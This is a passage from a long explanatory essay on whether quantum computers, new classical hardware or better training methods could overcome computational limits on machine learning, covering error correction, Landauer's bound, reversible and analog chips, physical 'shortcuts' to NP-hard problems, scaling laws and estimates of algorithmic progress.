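In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush and colleagues conclude that square-root speedups look unpromising without far better error correction, but that fourth-root speedups look much more promising. In the example above, a method that needed only N^(1/4) rounds would overtake the single chip after about 20 seconds. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a wide range of proposed applications, even with assumptions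 that favour the quantum computer. Faster quantum hardware would change the calculation, but current quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform basic operations faster than ordinary chips, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025).

### The state of the hardware

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that useful quantum calculations in chemistry, codebreaking or optimization would need between a billion and a trillion operations. Error rates are still far too high for that. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports that Quantinuum's Helios processor had a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. According to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?*, this was the rate per round of checks for a group of 73 qubits that only stored information. A calculation with a trillion operations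 would need a rate at least five million times lower.

Other machines have more logical qubits but weaker protection against errors. In September 2026, Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms with a code that detects errors but doesn't correct them (Ivezic, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, 2026). IBM and the University of Chicago also detected errors and discarded faulty runs in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026). They used 76 physical qubits to draw random samples that are believed to be hard for ordinary computers to produce. Discarding runs becomes impractical in long calculations because almost every run contains an error.

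Researchers disagree about whether any quantum computer has yet outperformed ordinary ones. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (March 2026) argues that several experiments have shown this, but found that less than half of the research community seemed to agree. None of those experiments solved a problem that anyone needed to solve for a reason other than demonstrating a quantum advantage.

### Which learning limits would fall

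Hardness proofs that rely on factoring, RSA or discrete logarithms would not apply to a learner with a large error-corrected quantum computer. In Kearns and Valiant's construction, for example, such a learner could factor the public key and decrypt every example. Polynomial-size Boolean formulas would still be hard to learn if unstructured lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Klivans and Sherstov proved that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn under that assumption, and polynomial-size formulas can express those intersections.

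| Learning problem | Basis of the limit | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Arunachalam and Temme's task | Discrete logarithms | Becomes easy |
| Boolean formulas (Kearns and Valiant) | RSA or factoring | This proof fails, but lattice problems still support the limit |
| Intersections of n^c halfspaces | Unstructured lattice problems | No known fast method |
| Parity with noise, from ordinary examples | LPN | No known fast method |
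| "Or" of "and" terms, from ordinary examples | Random k-SAT | No known fast method |
| Fitting a three-unit network | P ≠ NP | Still hard if NP is not contained in BQP |
| Labels set by separate coin tosses | None | Saves at most a constant factor |

The evidence on whether lattices resist quantum attack is mixed. CIRG estimates that Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the ciphers now in use. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and Ryan recommends reassessing the strength of the standard ciphers. But the learning theorems rely on unstructured lattices, and according to CIRG some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for those.

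Claims of faster quantum attacks also need unusual caution, because no existing machine can run them. Schneier made this point in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) about Chen's algorithm, which proved flawed within days. In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three researchers refuted it the same month by proving that the algorithm itself could not work, so correcting Simon's analysis would not fix it.

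A quantum computer can do little about the limit in the table's last row, because that limit comes from the amount of information needed. Wim van Dam showed in 1998 that a machine that can query labels in superposition can learn all of them with slightly more than half as many queries as there are labels. For the 30 yes-or-no features in the first section, that is still about 537 million queries.

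## What could new kinds of classical hardware change?

Engineers are also developing new classical machines, which do not rely on quantum superposition. Supporters claim that these machines will do the same computations for less money and energy, which is plausible because hardware has been getting cheaper for decades. A separate claim is that they will avoid the steep growth in time and other resources that makes hard problems hard. The best-known proposals for achieving this either require exponential resources that their supporters overlooked or depend on physics that nobody has observed.

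### Cost and energy so far

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the average rate lasted another ten years, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much computation.

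That estimate leaves out the gains from using less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which at best made chips about eight times faster, and they have little or no room to go further.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. The best chips become 40% more efficient each year (Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that whole AI supercomputers became 34% more efficient each year, while the power needed by the leading machines doubled annually.

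### Landauer's bound and the room that remains

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. The bit could be 0 or 1 before the erasure but is in one fixed state afterwards, so the device loses entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the device must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

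Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, but an operation erases many bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that multiplying two 4-bit numbers requires switching at least 30 transistors, and that this number grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit multiplication would then switch about 480. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses about 500,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a leading chip from 2026 would be about four times as efficient as the H100.

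Ordinary chips cannot get close to Landauer's bound, because thermal noise would keep flipping bits at such low energies. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), reliable logic needs about 100kT per switch, which is 144 times the bound. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips that only run them could use less energy per switch.

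Ho and colleagues also count the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. Their central estimate is that ordinary chips can become about 207 times more energy-efficient than the H100, give or take a factor of roughly five. If efficiency improves by 34% to 40% a year, chips would reach that limit 16 to 18 years after the H100, around 2040. For a learning task that requires 2ⁿ steps, a 207-fold gain raises the largest feasible n by less than eight.

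*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much higher minimum energy of about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is only seven times more efficient than the H100. It cites Ho and colleagues in support, but their central estimate for a 16-bit operation is about 30 times lower.

| Process | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
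| One reliable switch | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 144 |
| One 16-bit operation at the limit for ordinary chips (Ho and colleagues) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 million |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |
| Reading a 16-bit number from separate memory | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 28 billion |

Energy is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, the total would fall only elevenfold, so further cost reductions will eventually depend on energy efficiency too.

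### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it. An ordinary "and" gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10. The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit if both are 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits. A whole program can also avoid erasing information if it calculates the answer, copies it, and runs backwards to return its working memory to the starting state.

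In practice, the main benefit of reversible circuits is that they can recover energy that standard circuits waste. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that a standard circuit that erases a bit throws away all the electrical energy that stored it, which is about a million times Landauer's bound. A reversible circuit can return much of this energy to the power supply if the voltages rise and fall gradually. Running the circuit ten times slower cuts the energy lost per operation to roughly a tenth. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and steps, which use up part of the saving.

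Slower chips are expensive because the same work takes more of them. Suppose a reversible chip cost as much as an H100, ran ten times slower and used a tenth of the energy per operation. Matching one H100 would take ten reversible chips, which would add $270,000 to the purchase price and save $2,700 in electricity over five years. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper, or electricity far more expensive, for the savings to cover the extra purchase price.

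Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that a test chip from the London company Vaire used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes storing bits in electron spins instead, and calculates that gates built this way could eventually use less than kT ln 2 of energy each.

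*Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes an experiment that moved bits around a superconducting ring at about 4 kelvin while dissipating less energy per shift than Landauer's bound, kT ln 2. Moving a bit destroys no information, so the result agrees with Landauer's principle. A ring that included parts designed for reversible logic dissipated about 16 times the bound.

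Cooling takes away much of the advantage of such cold devices. Landauer's bound is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at room temperature, but the laws of thermodynamics require a refrigerator to use at least 70 joules to remove one joule of heat from something that cold. Including refrigeration, a device that erases bits therefore needs at least as much energy per erased bit as Landauer's bound at room temperature, and real refrigerators are much less efficient than the ideal. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses about five times the bound to flip, but its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips shrinks considerably once cooling is included.

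### Other chips for machine learning

Computers use much of their energy to move data. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, reading a 16-bit number from separate memory takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it, so chips have to reuse each number they read many times. More energy-efficient designs are possible. On the most generous estimates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), the human brain does up to 100 times as much computation per joule as the best AI chips.

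Analog chips can do arithmetic in the memory that stores a neural network's weights. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it. The current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. If two components have conductances of 2 and 3 and receive voltages of 4 and 1, the wire carries 8 + 3 = 11 units of current. A grid of such components multiplies a matrix by a vector in one step. In 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported in *Nature* that chips of this kind recognized speech almost as accurately as software. The chips performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about nine times the H100's figure, though with less precise arithmetic.

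Optical chips multiply by letting beams of light interfere. In 2017, Yichen Shen and colleagues used one to recognize spoken vowels. The chip was right 77% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary computer. By 2025, the company Lightmatter had reported in *Nature* that its optical processor ran standard image and language networks with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. But the processor performed only about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, fewer than the H100.

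In neuromorphic chips, many small units with their own memory send each other brief signals only when there is new information to pass on, much like nerve cells. In 2021, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from the company's Loihi chip and found large savings in time and energy for some brain-like networks with feedback, but little or no benefit for conventional deep networks.

Thermodynamic computers use the random motion that other chips have to suppress. To solve the equation 2x = 6, for example, an engineer can build a circuit whose energy is x² − 6x. Heat makes x fluctuate, but its average is 3, where the energy is lowest. Many linked circuits can solve a large system of equations the same way. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the measuring time, so each extra decimal digit takes 100 times as long. The method therefore suits neural networks, which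 often need only a few digits.

Most of the results for machine learning come from simulations. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) simulated a machine that matched a simple neural network on a standard classification task and came within 40% of the best efficiency that thermodynamics allows. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such hardware generates data using a ten-thousandth to a millionth of the energy that graphics chips need. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that faster answers take more energy.

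Engineers have demonstrated thermodynamic hardware on several platforms, including ordinary digital circuits, according to *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026). Kamal and Pedram also design a superconducting image generator that borrows the idea of reading out an average. Image generators are a natural target because they work by solving differential equations, which analog circuits do directly (*Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, 2026).

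Large savings on some tasks are therefore plausible. But according to Epoch AI, every frontier AI product in November 2026 still ran on specialized chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. To lower the cost of frontier AI, a new kind of chip would have to beat these on a complete model, including memory and communication.

### The extended Church–Turing thesis

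None of the savings described so far changes how fast the resources needed to solve hard problems grow with problem size. Most computer scientists expect the same of any classical machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical device can. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine with access to random bits can also do so efficiently, in a number of steps polynomial in the time, space and energy the device uses.

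According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any physical device with at most polynomial overhead. This is a claim about physics, so nobody can prove it by mathematics alone. Quantum computers are probably an exception, because of Shor's factoring algorithm, but nobody has found a classical exception. If the thesis holds for classical devices, an ordinary computer could simulate any classical device that solved 3-SAT with polynomial resources, and so could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The hardness theorems about learning would then apply to new classical machines too, provided the theorems' assumptions are true.

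Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* tests many proposed exceptions by counting every resource they use. The simplest case is massive parallelism. A machine with 10²⁰ processors, or 10²⁰ strands of DNA, does in one step what a single processor does in 10²⁰ steps. This adds only 66 variables to the largest formula that exhaustive search can handle.

### Machines that settle into an answer

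Soap films are a famous example of a physical system that seems to solve a hard problem instantly. The NP-hard Steiner tree problem is to connect points on a plane with lines of the smallest total length, adding junctions where they help. If someone puts pegs between two glass plates and dips them in soapy water, a film forms between the pegs. Because the film tends to shrink, it seems to settle into the shortest network. Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* (2004) that an ordinary computer could simulate the film efficiently, and that P therefore equals NP.

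Aaronson tried it with three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network. Dipping the same pegs again could give a different result, and some films did not connect all the pegs.

A soap film stops shrinking when every small change would make it longer, which can happen before it reaches the shortest possible length. For example, suppose four pegs form a rectangle 5 cm wide and 4 cm high. The shortest network connecting them has a horizontal bar in the middle and a total length of 11.93 cm. Another has a vertical bar and a length of 12.66 cm. A film with the vertical bar would have to stretch to about 12.81 cm before it could shrink to the shortest network, so it may stay as it is. The number of such traps can grow exponentially with the number of pegs. Bringsjord and Taylor's simulation would get stuck in the same traps as the real film.

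Aaronson says the same of other systems that relax to low energy, including folding proteins. Natural proteins fold reliably, probably because evolution selected those that don't get stuck in higher-energy states. A protein designed to represent a hard 3-SAT formula would not have gone through that selection, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fold as reliably.

Ising machines are engineered versions of the same idea. They consist of linked units that each point up or down. The engineer sets each link to have lower energy either when its two units agree or when they disagree. If every link is set for disagreement, the lowest-energy state solves the Max Cut problem, with the "up" units as one group and the "down" units as the other. When three units are all linked to one another, at least two must point the same way, so at most two of the three links can join units that disagree.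 Finding the lowest energy is NP-hard in general.

Engineers have built Ising machines from lasers, electronic oscillators and magnetic components, and report good solutions to problems with thousands of units in a fraction of a second. These solutions can be useful, but finding them is a much weaker result than guaranteeing the best one. OpenAI proved in October 2026, along with the Unique Games Conjecture, that even guaranteeing more than about 87.8% of the maximum cut is NP-hard. Like soap films, the machines get stuck in solutions that small changes can't improve, and no one has shown that the time to escape grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Ordinary computers can also simulate the physics. In 2019 Hayato Goto and colleagues at Toshiba turned the equations of such a system into an algorithm, and a digital chip running it found good solutions to a 2,000-unit problem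 faster than a laser-based Ising machine.

### Unlimited precision

Arnold Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine able to add, subtract, multiply, divide or round real numbers of any precision in a single step could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. It could do this by packing an exponential amount of information into one number. Starting with 2 and squaring it n times gives a number with more than 2ⁿ bits, all of which the machine can then process in one step.

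No physical quantity can hold that much information. Storing just 100 bits in a voltage between 0 and 1 volt requires distinguishing levels less than 10⁻³⁰ volts apart. Physicists also have strong theoretical reasons to think that any region of space, and therefore any storage device, can hold at most about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. A number with 2³⁰⁰ bits would need a surface nearly three million times as large as the Earth's.

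Memcomputing, which stores and processes data in the same components, ran into the same problem. Traversa, Ramella and colleagues built a device for the subset-sum problem, described in *Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources and collective states* (2014). They reported that it finds the answer in one step and that the number of components grows in proportion to the size of the problem. The device combines waves so that the sum of every subset appears as a frequency in the output. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9, the frequencies are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17, so some subset adds up to 14 but none adds up to 13.

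The output is hard to measure. With 100 numbers, the signal mixes 2¹⁰⁰ frequencies, and the one that matters may make up less than 10⁻³⁰ of it. Markov's *A review of "Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources"* (2014) points out that Traversa and colleagues' running time excludes this measurement, which needs exponentially growing resources. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) makes the same criticism.

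A later design avoids the measurement problem by giving its answers as ordinary zeros and ones. *Polynomial-time solution of prime factorization and NP-hard problems with digital memcomputing machines* (2015) describes circuits whose logic gates work in both directions. To factor 15, a user fixes the output of a multiplication circuit at 15 and waits for the inputs to settle at 3 and 5. In simulations of small cases, the resources needed grew only polynomially. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove P = NP, because finding a suitable machine might take exponential resources.

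*A Survey and Discussion of Memcomputing Machines* (2017) considers the evidence inconclusive because it depends on unproved claims about the worst case, but regards memcomputing as a promising energy-efficient approach for special purposes. The simulations of memcomputing machines ran on ordinary computers, so if they scaled polynomially for factoring, anyone could use them to break RSA. The teams that set the factoring records of September 2026 still used the standard method.

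### Relativity and time loops

Relativity offers a different way to get more computing time. A traveller could leave a computer running on Earth, fly at nearly the speed of light and return after a trip that was short by their own clock to find its computation finished. At a fraction v of the speed of light, each year on board corresponds to 1/√(1 − v²) years on Earth.

This time the energy required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Accelerating a 70 kg traveller enough for one year on board to equal 1,000 years on Earth takes about 6 × 10²¹ joules, roughly ten times the energy that humanity uses in a year, not counting the spacecraft. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, having 1,000 times as long to solve it allows only about ten more variables. Each further variable doubles the energy, and Aaronson notes that the fuel tank would eventually be so large that fuel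 from its far end would take exponential time to reach the engine.

Another idea is a machine that completes infinitely many steps in two seconds by taking one second for the first step, half a second for the next, then a quarter, and so on. After about 144 steps, each step would have to be shorter than the physical minimum of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

A computer that could send information back in time could find an assignment of values that satisfies a formula without hidden exponential use of resources. Suppose the computer receives a number from its own future that represents an assignment of values to the formula's variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the computer sends the same number back in time. Otherwise it adds one (returning to zero after the largest number) and sends that. In a consistent history, the number sent must match the number received, so if only assignment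 5 works, the computer must receive 5. But nobody has any evidence that such time loops exist.

Aaronson suggests treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, like the ban on sending signals faster than light. The principle would rule out time loops and unlimited precision. Its mathematical part includes the claim that P ≠ NP, and its physical part is the claim that no device can search an unstructured list exponentially faster than an ordinary computer. A new algorithm could refute the mathematical part without new hardware.

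## How fast do better training methods lower the cost of learning?

In practice, the cost of training constrains AI developers long before any limit set by a theorem or by physics. A model's error usually falls as a small power of the computation used to train it, so each further improvement takes many times more computation than the last. This pattern comes from experiments, and nobody has proved that learning must follow it. Better training methods have steadily reduced the computation needed to reach any given error.

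### How a scaling law works

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts the loss from the resources used. A simple version is

loss = E + k/Cᵃ,

where C is the amount of computation and E, k and a are constants. No model can get below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the excess loss, and halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as much computation.

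*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent a of 0.093 from its own experiments and 0.154 from earlier work at DeepMind. Suppose a is 0.154, E is 1.9, and a training run costing $1,000 leaves an excess loss of 1. Each halving of the excess loss then multiplies the cost by 90. The last column gives the probability p that corresponds to the loss.

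| Cost of training | Excess loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| $90,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.1% |
| $8.1 million | 0.25 | 2.15 | 11.6% |
| $730 million | 0.125 | 2.025 | 13.2% |

Unlimited computation would raise the probability only to 15%. If a were 0.093, each halving would take about 1,700 times as much computation as the one before. The law predicts loss, but it gives little information about which tasks a model with that loss can do.

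If methods and hardware stayed the same, ten years of computing on a fixed budget under such a law would reduce the excess loss by only 30% compared with one year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that this is why the field organizes itself around repeatedly making computation more efficient.

### A forecast from 2020

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues used this kind of relationship in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to predict that deep learning would soon become too expensive to improve. They searched 1,058 papers for error rates and the computation used to achieve them, in five areas including image recognition and translation. On ImageNet, computation grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error therefore took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. A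 cruder measure, based on hardware and training time, gave an exponent of about 14.

Statistical theory allows a much lower exponent. With n examples, error falls at best as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, each example also takes four times as much computation, so the total computation rises 16-fold. Thompson and colleagues took the gap between 16 and 512 as a sign that much better methods might exist.

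The best ImageNet error rate in the data for "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" was 11.5%. The paper predicted that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost about $10²⁰. It did not predict that anyone would spend this much, and concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". These estimates depend heavily on the exponent relating computation to error rate. If it were 9 instead of about 14, reaching 5% would take only 1,800 times as much computation.

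As far as is known, the ImageNet part of the forecast has held up. Google's CoCa model reached an error of 9.0% in 2022, still far from 5%. But this is weak support for the forecast, because some of the remaining errors come from wrong or ambiguous labels, which more computation cannot fix.

Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would continue to depend on computation, but the cost did not become prohibitive nearly as soon as they expected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,000 times the figure Thompson and colleagues gave for the ImageNet record of 2020. Companies have paid for this growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly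 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Their forecast also assumed that methods would not become much more efficient. In a check on their results, they estimated that three years of improvements in algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing power, or about 2.2-fold a year. Researchers have since tried to measure this rate directly.

### Measuring the rate

One way to measure progress in training methods is to fix a level of performance and track how much computation is needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained well-known image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months.

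Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining. They started from a more detailed scaling law,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about 6ND operations. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, as if every parameter and token became more useful over time. Fitting the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 gives the rate of growth. If models from 2020 typically matched the loss of models from 2018 with a quarter of the computation, for example, the fit would credit two years of progress with a factor of four. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and preferred those that best predicted models left out of the fit.

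They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. In the example above, better methods alone would take about four and a half years to match the effect of a 90-fold increase in computation, which would halve the excess loss. If computation also grew fivefold a year, halving the excess loss would take less than two years.

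Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, more than the 7,400-fold that halving every 8.4 months would give over nine years. They warn that they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Their method also has trouble separating better algorithms from larger budgets, since both increased at the same time, and it cannot separate better algorithms from better data. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that Ho and colleagues treat all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than their estimate because of this.

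### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the type of network that the transformer replaced, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

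The missing gains seem to come from changes that matter more in larger training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the transformers' loss fell faster as computation increased. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

If a new training method's loss falls with a larger exponent than an old one's, the measured gain grows with the amount of computation, even if nobody invents anything further. Suppose that the two methods do equally well with one unit of computation, and that their excess loss then falls as 1/C^0.08 for the old method and 1/C^0.10 for the new one, where C is the number of units. With 10⁴ units, the new method does as well as the old one does with 10⁵, a tenfold gain. With 10⁸ units, it does as well as the old one does with 10¹⁰, a hundredfold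 gain.

Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a roughly 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from DeepMind's 2022 finding, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that developers should increase data as fast as model size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total. Everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6 over 11 years, or about 9% a year.

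The apparent speed of progress therefore depends on the baseline. A modern transformer that uses only part of its weights for each token increases its advantage over an LSTM by about 63% a year as both models grow, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the training runs of 2023 used at least 10,000 times as much computation as any of the experiments. Small errors in the exponents would change the figure of 352 considerably. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers.

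If the finding is right, progress in algorithms would slow when computing budgets stop growing. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they knew budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for, and found, a different kind of improvement.

### Estimates from 2026

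Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much of the gain comes from data. They trained small models with combinations of publicly available training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At their largest scale, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The data improved mostly through better filtering of web text. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think their experiment understates the value of the recipes, because many of them made much larger training runs possible.

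Other recent estimates are far higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, wrote for Epoch AI that the best guess was now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimate includes gains from better data and from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the least computing power used to train a model to each level of a capability index.

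| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, measured at small scale | 1.2× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025, including data | 1.6× |
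| Epoch AI | Recent models, all stages of training, including data | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60× |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Matching an existing model is easier than developing a more advanced one, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of the training computation, though BERT had to be trained first. Even when estimates agree, they may do so by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that all find a halving every six to eight months, and argues that one of them, based on the falling price of running models, mostly reflects distillation.

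The lower figures are the better guide to how quickly improved training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a level of performance no model has reached before. Even these figures imply a considerable reduction each year, in addition to the gains from cheaper hardware.

### Jumps and small steps

Small, steady improvements do little to support the breakthrough objection, because a forecaster can include them in the trend. The objection depends on discoveries that forecasters could not have predicted from any trend.

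*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* found that classical algorithms have improved very unevenly. The gain from a better algorithm also depends on the size of the problem, n. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is 1,000 and about 50,000 when n is a million. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote both that survey and the 2020 forecast, says in MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* that for billions or trillions of data points, better algorithms matter substantially more than better hardware.

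Practical programs tend to improve more smoothly. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found mostly incremental gains, which added up to between half and all of what hardware contributed. For example, no single discovery accounts for the improvement in satisfiability solvers from the early 2000s to 2019. In an experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, the 2019 solvers running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as the older solvers running on 2019 computers.

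In machine learning, the transformer is the best candidate for a jump in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the computation needed for training about 77-fold at the scale used in 2017, equal to more than four years of progress at the average rate. Ho and colleagues estimate only a 7.2-fold cut, or about two years of progress, but they assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may be another jump. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes their gains as equal to the transformer's on some benchmarks, though they use much more computation to answer each question.

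Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.154, even this 77-fold gain only roughly halves the excess loss. A larger exponent would help far more. Raising it from 0.093 to 0.154 would cut the compute needed for each halving from a 1,700-fold increase to a 90-fold one. Ben Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that, with the right method for choosing which examples to keep, error can even fall exponentially as the data grows. If that worked for large language models, the practical limit would mostly disappear. So far, according to Gundlach and colleagues, most text collections differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

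This progress does little to overcome the limits set by the hardness theorems. For a learning task that requires 2ⁿ steps, the whole 22,000-fold gain would raise the largest feasible n by about 14.

### Training methods invented by AI

AI systems might find jumps that people have missed, as they did for several classical problems in October 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this with SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. SDPO had been published too recently for either model to have seen it.

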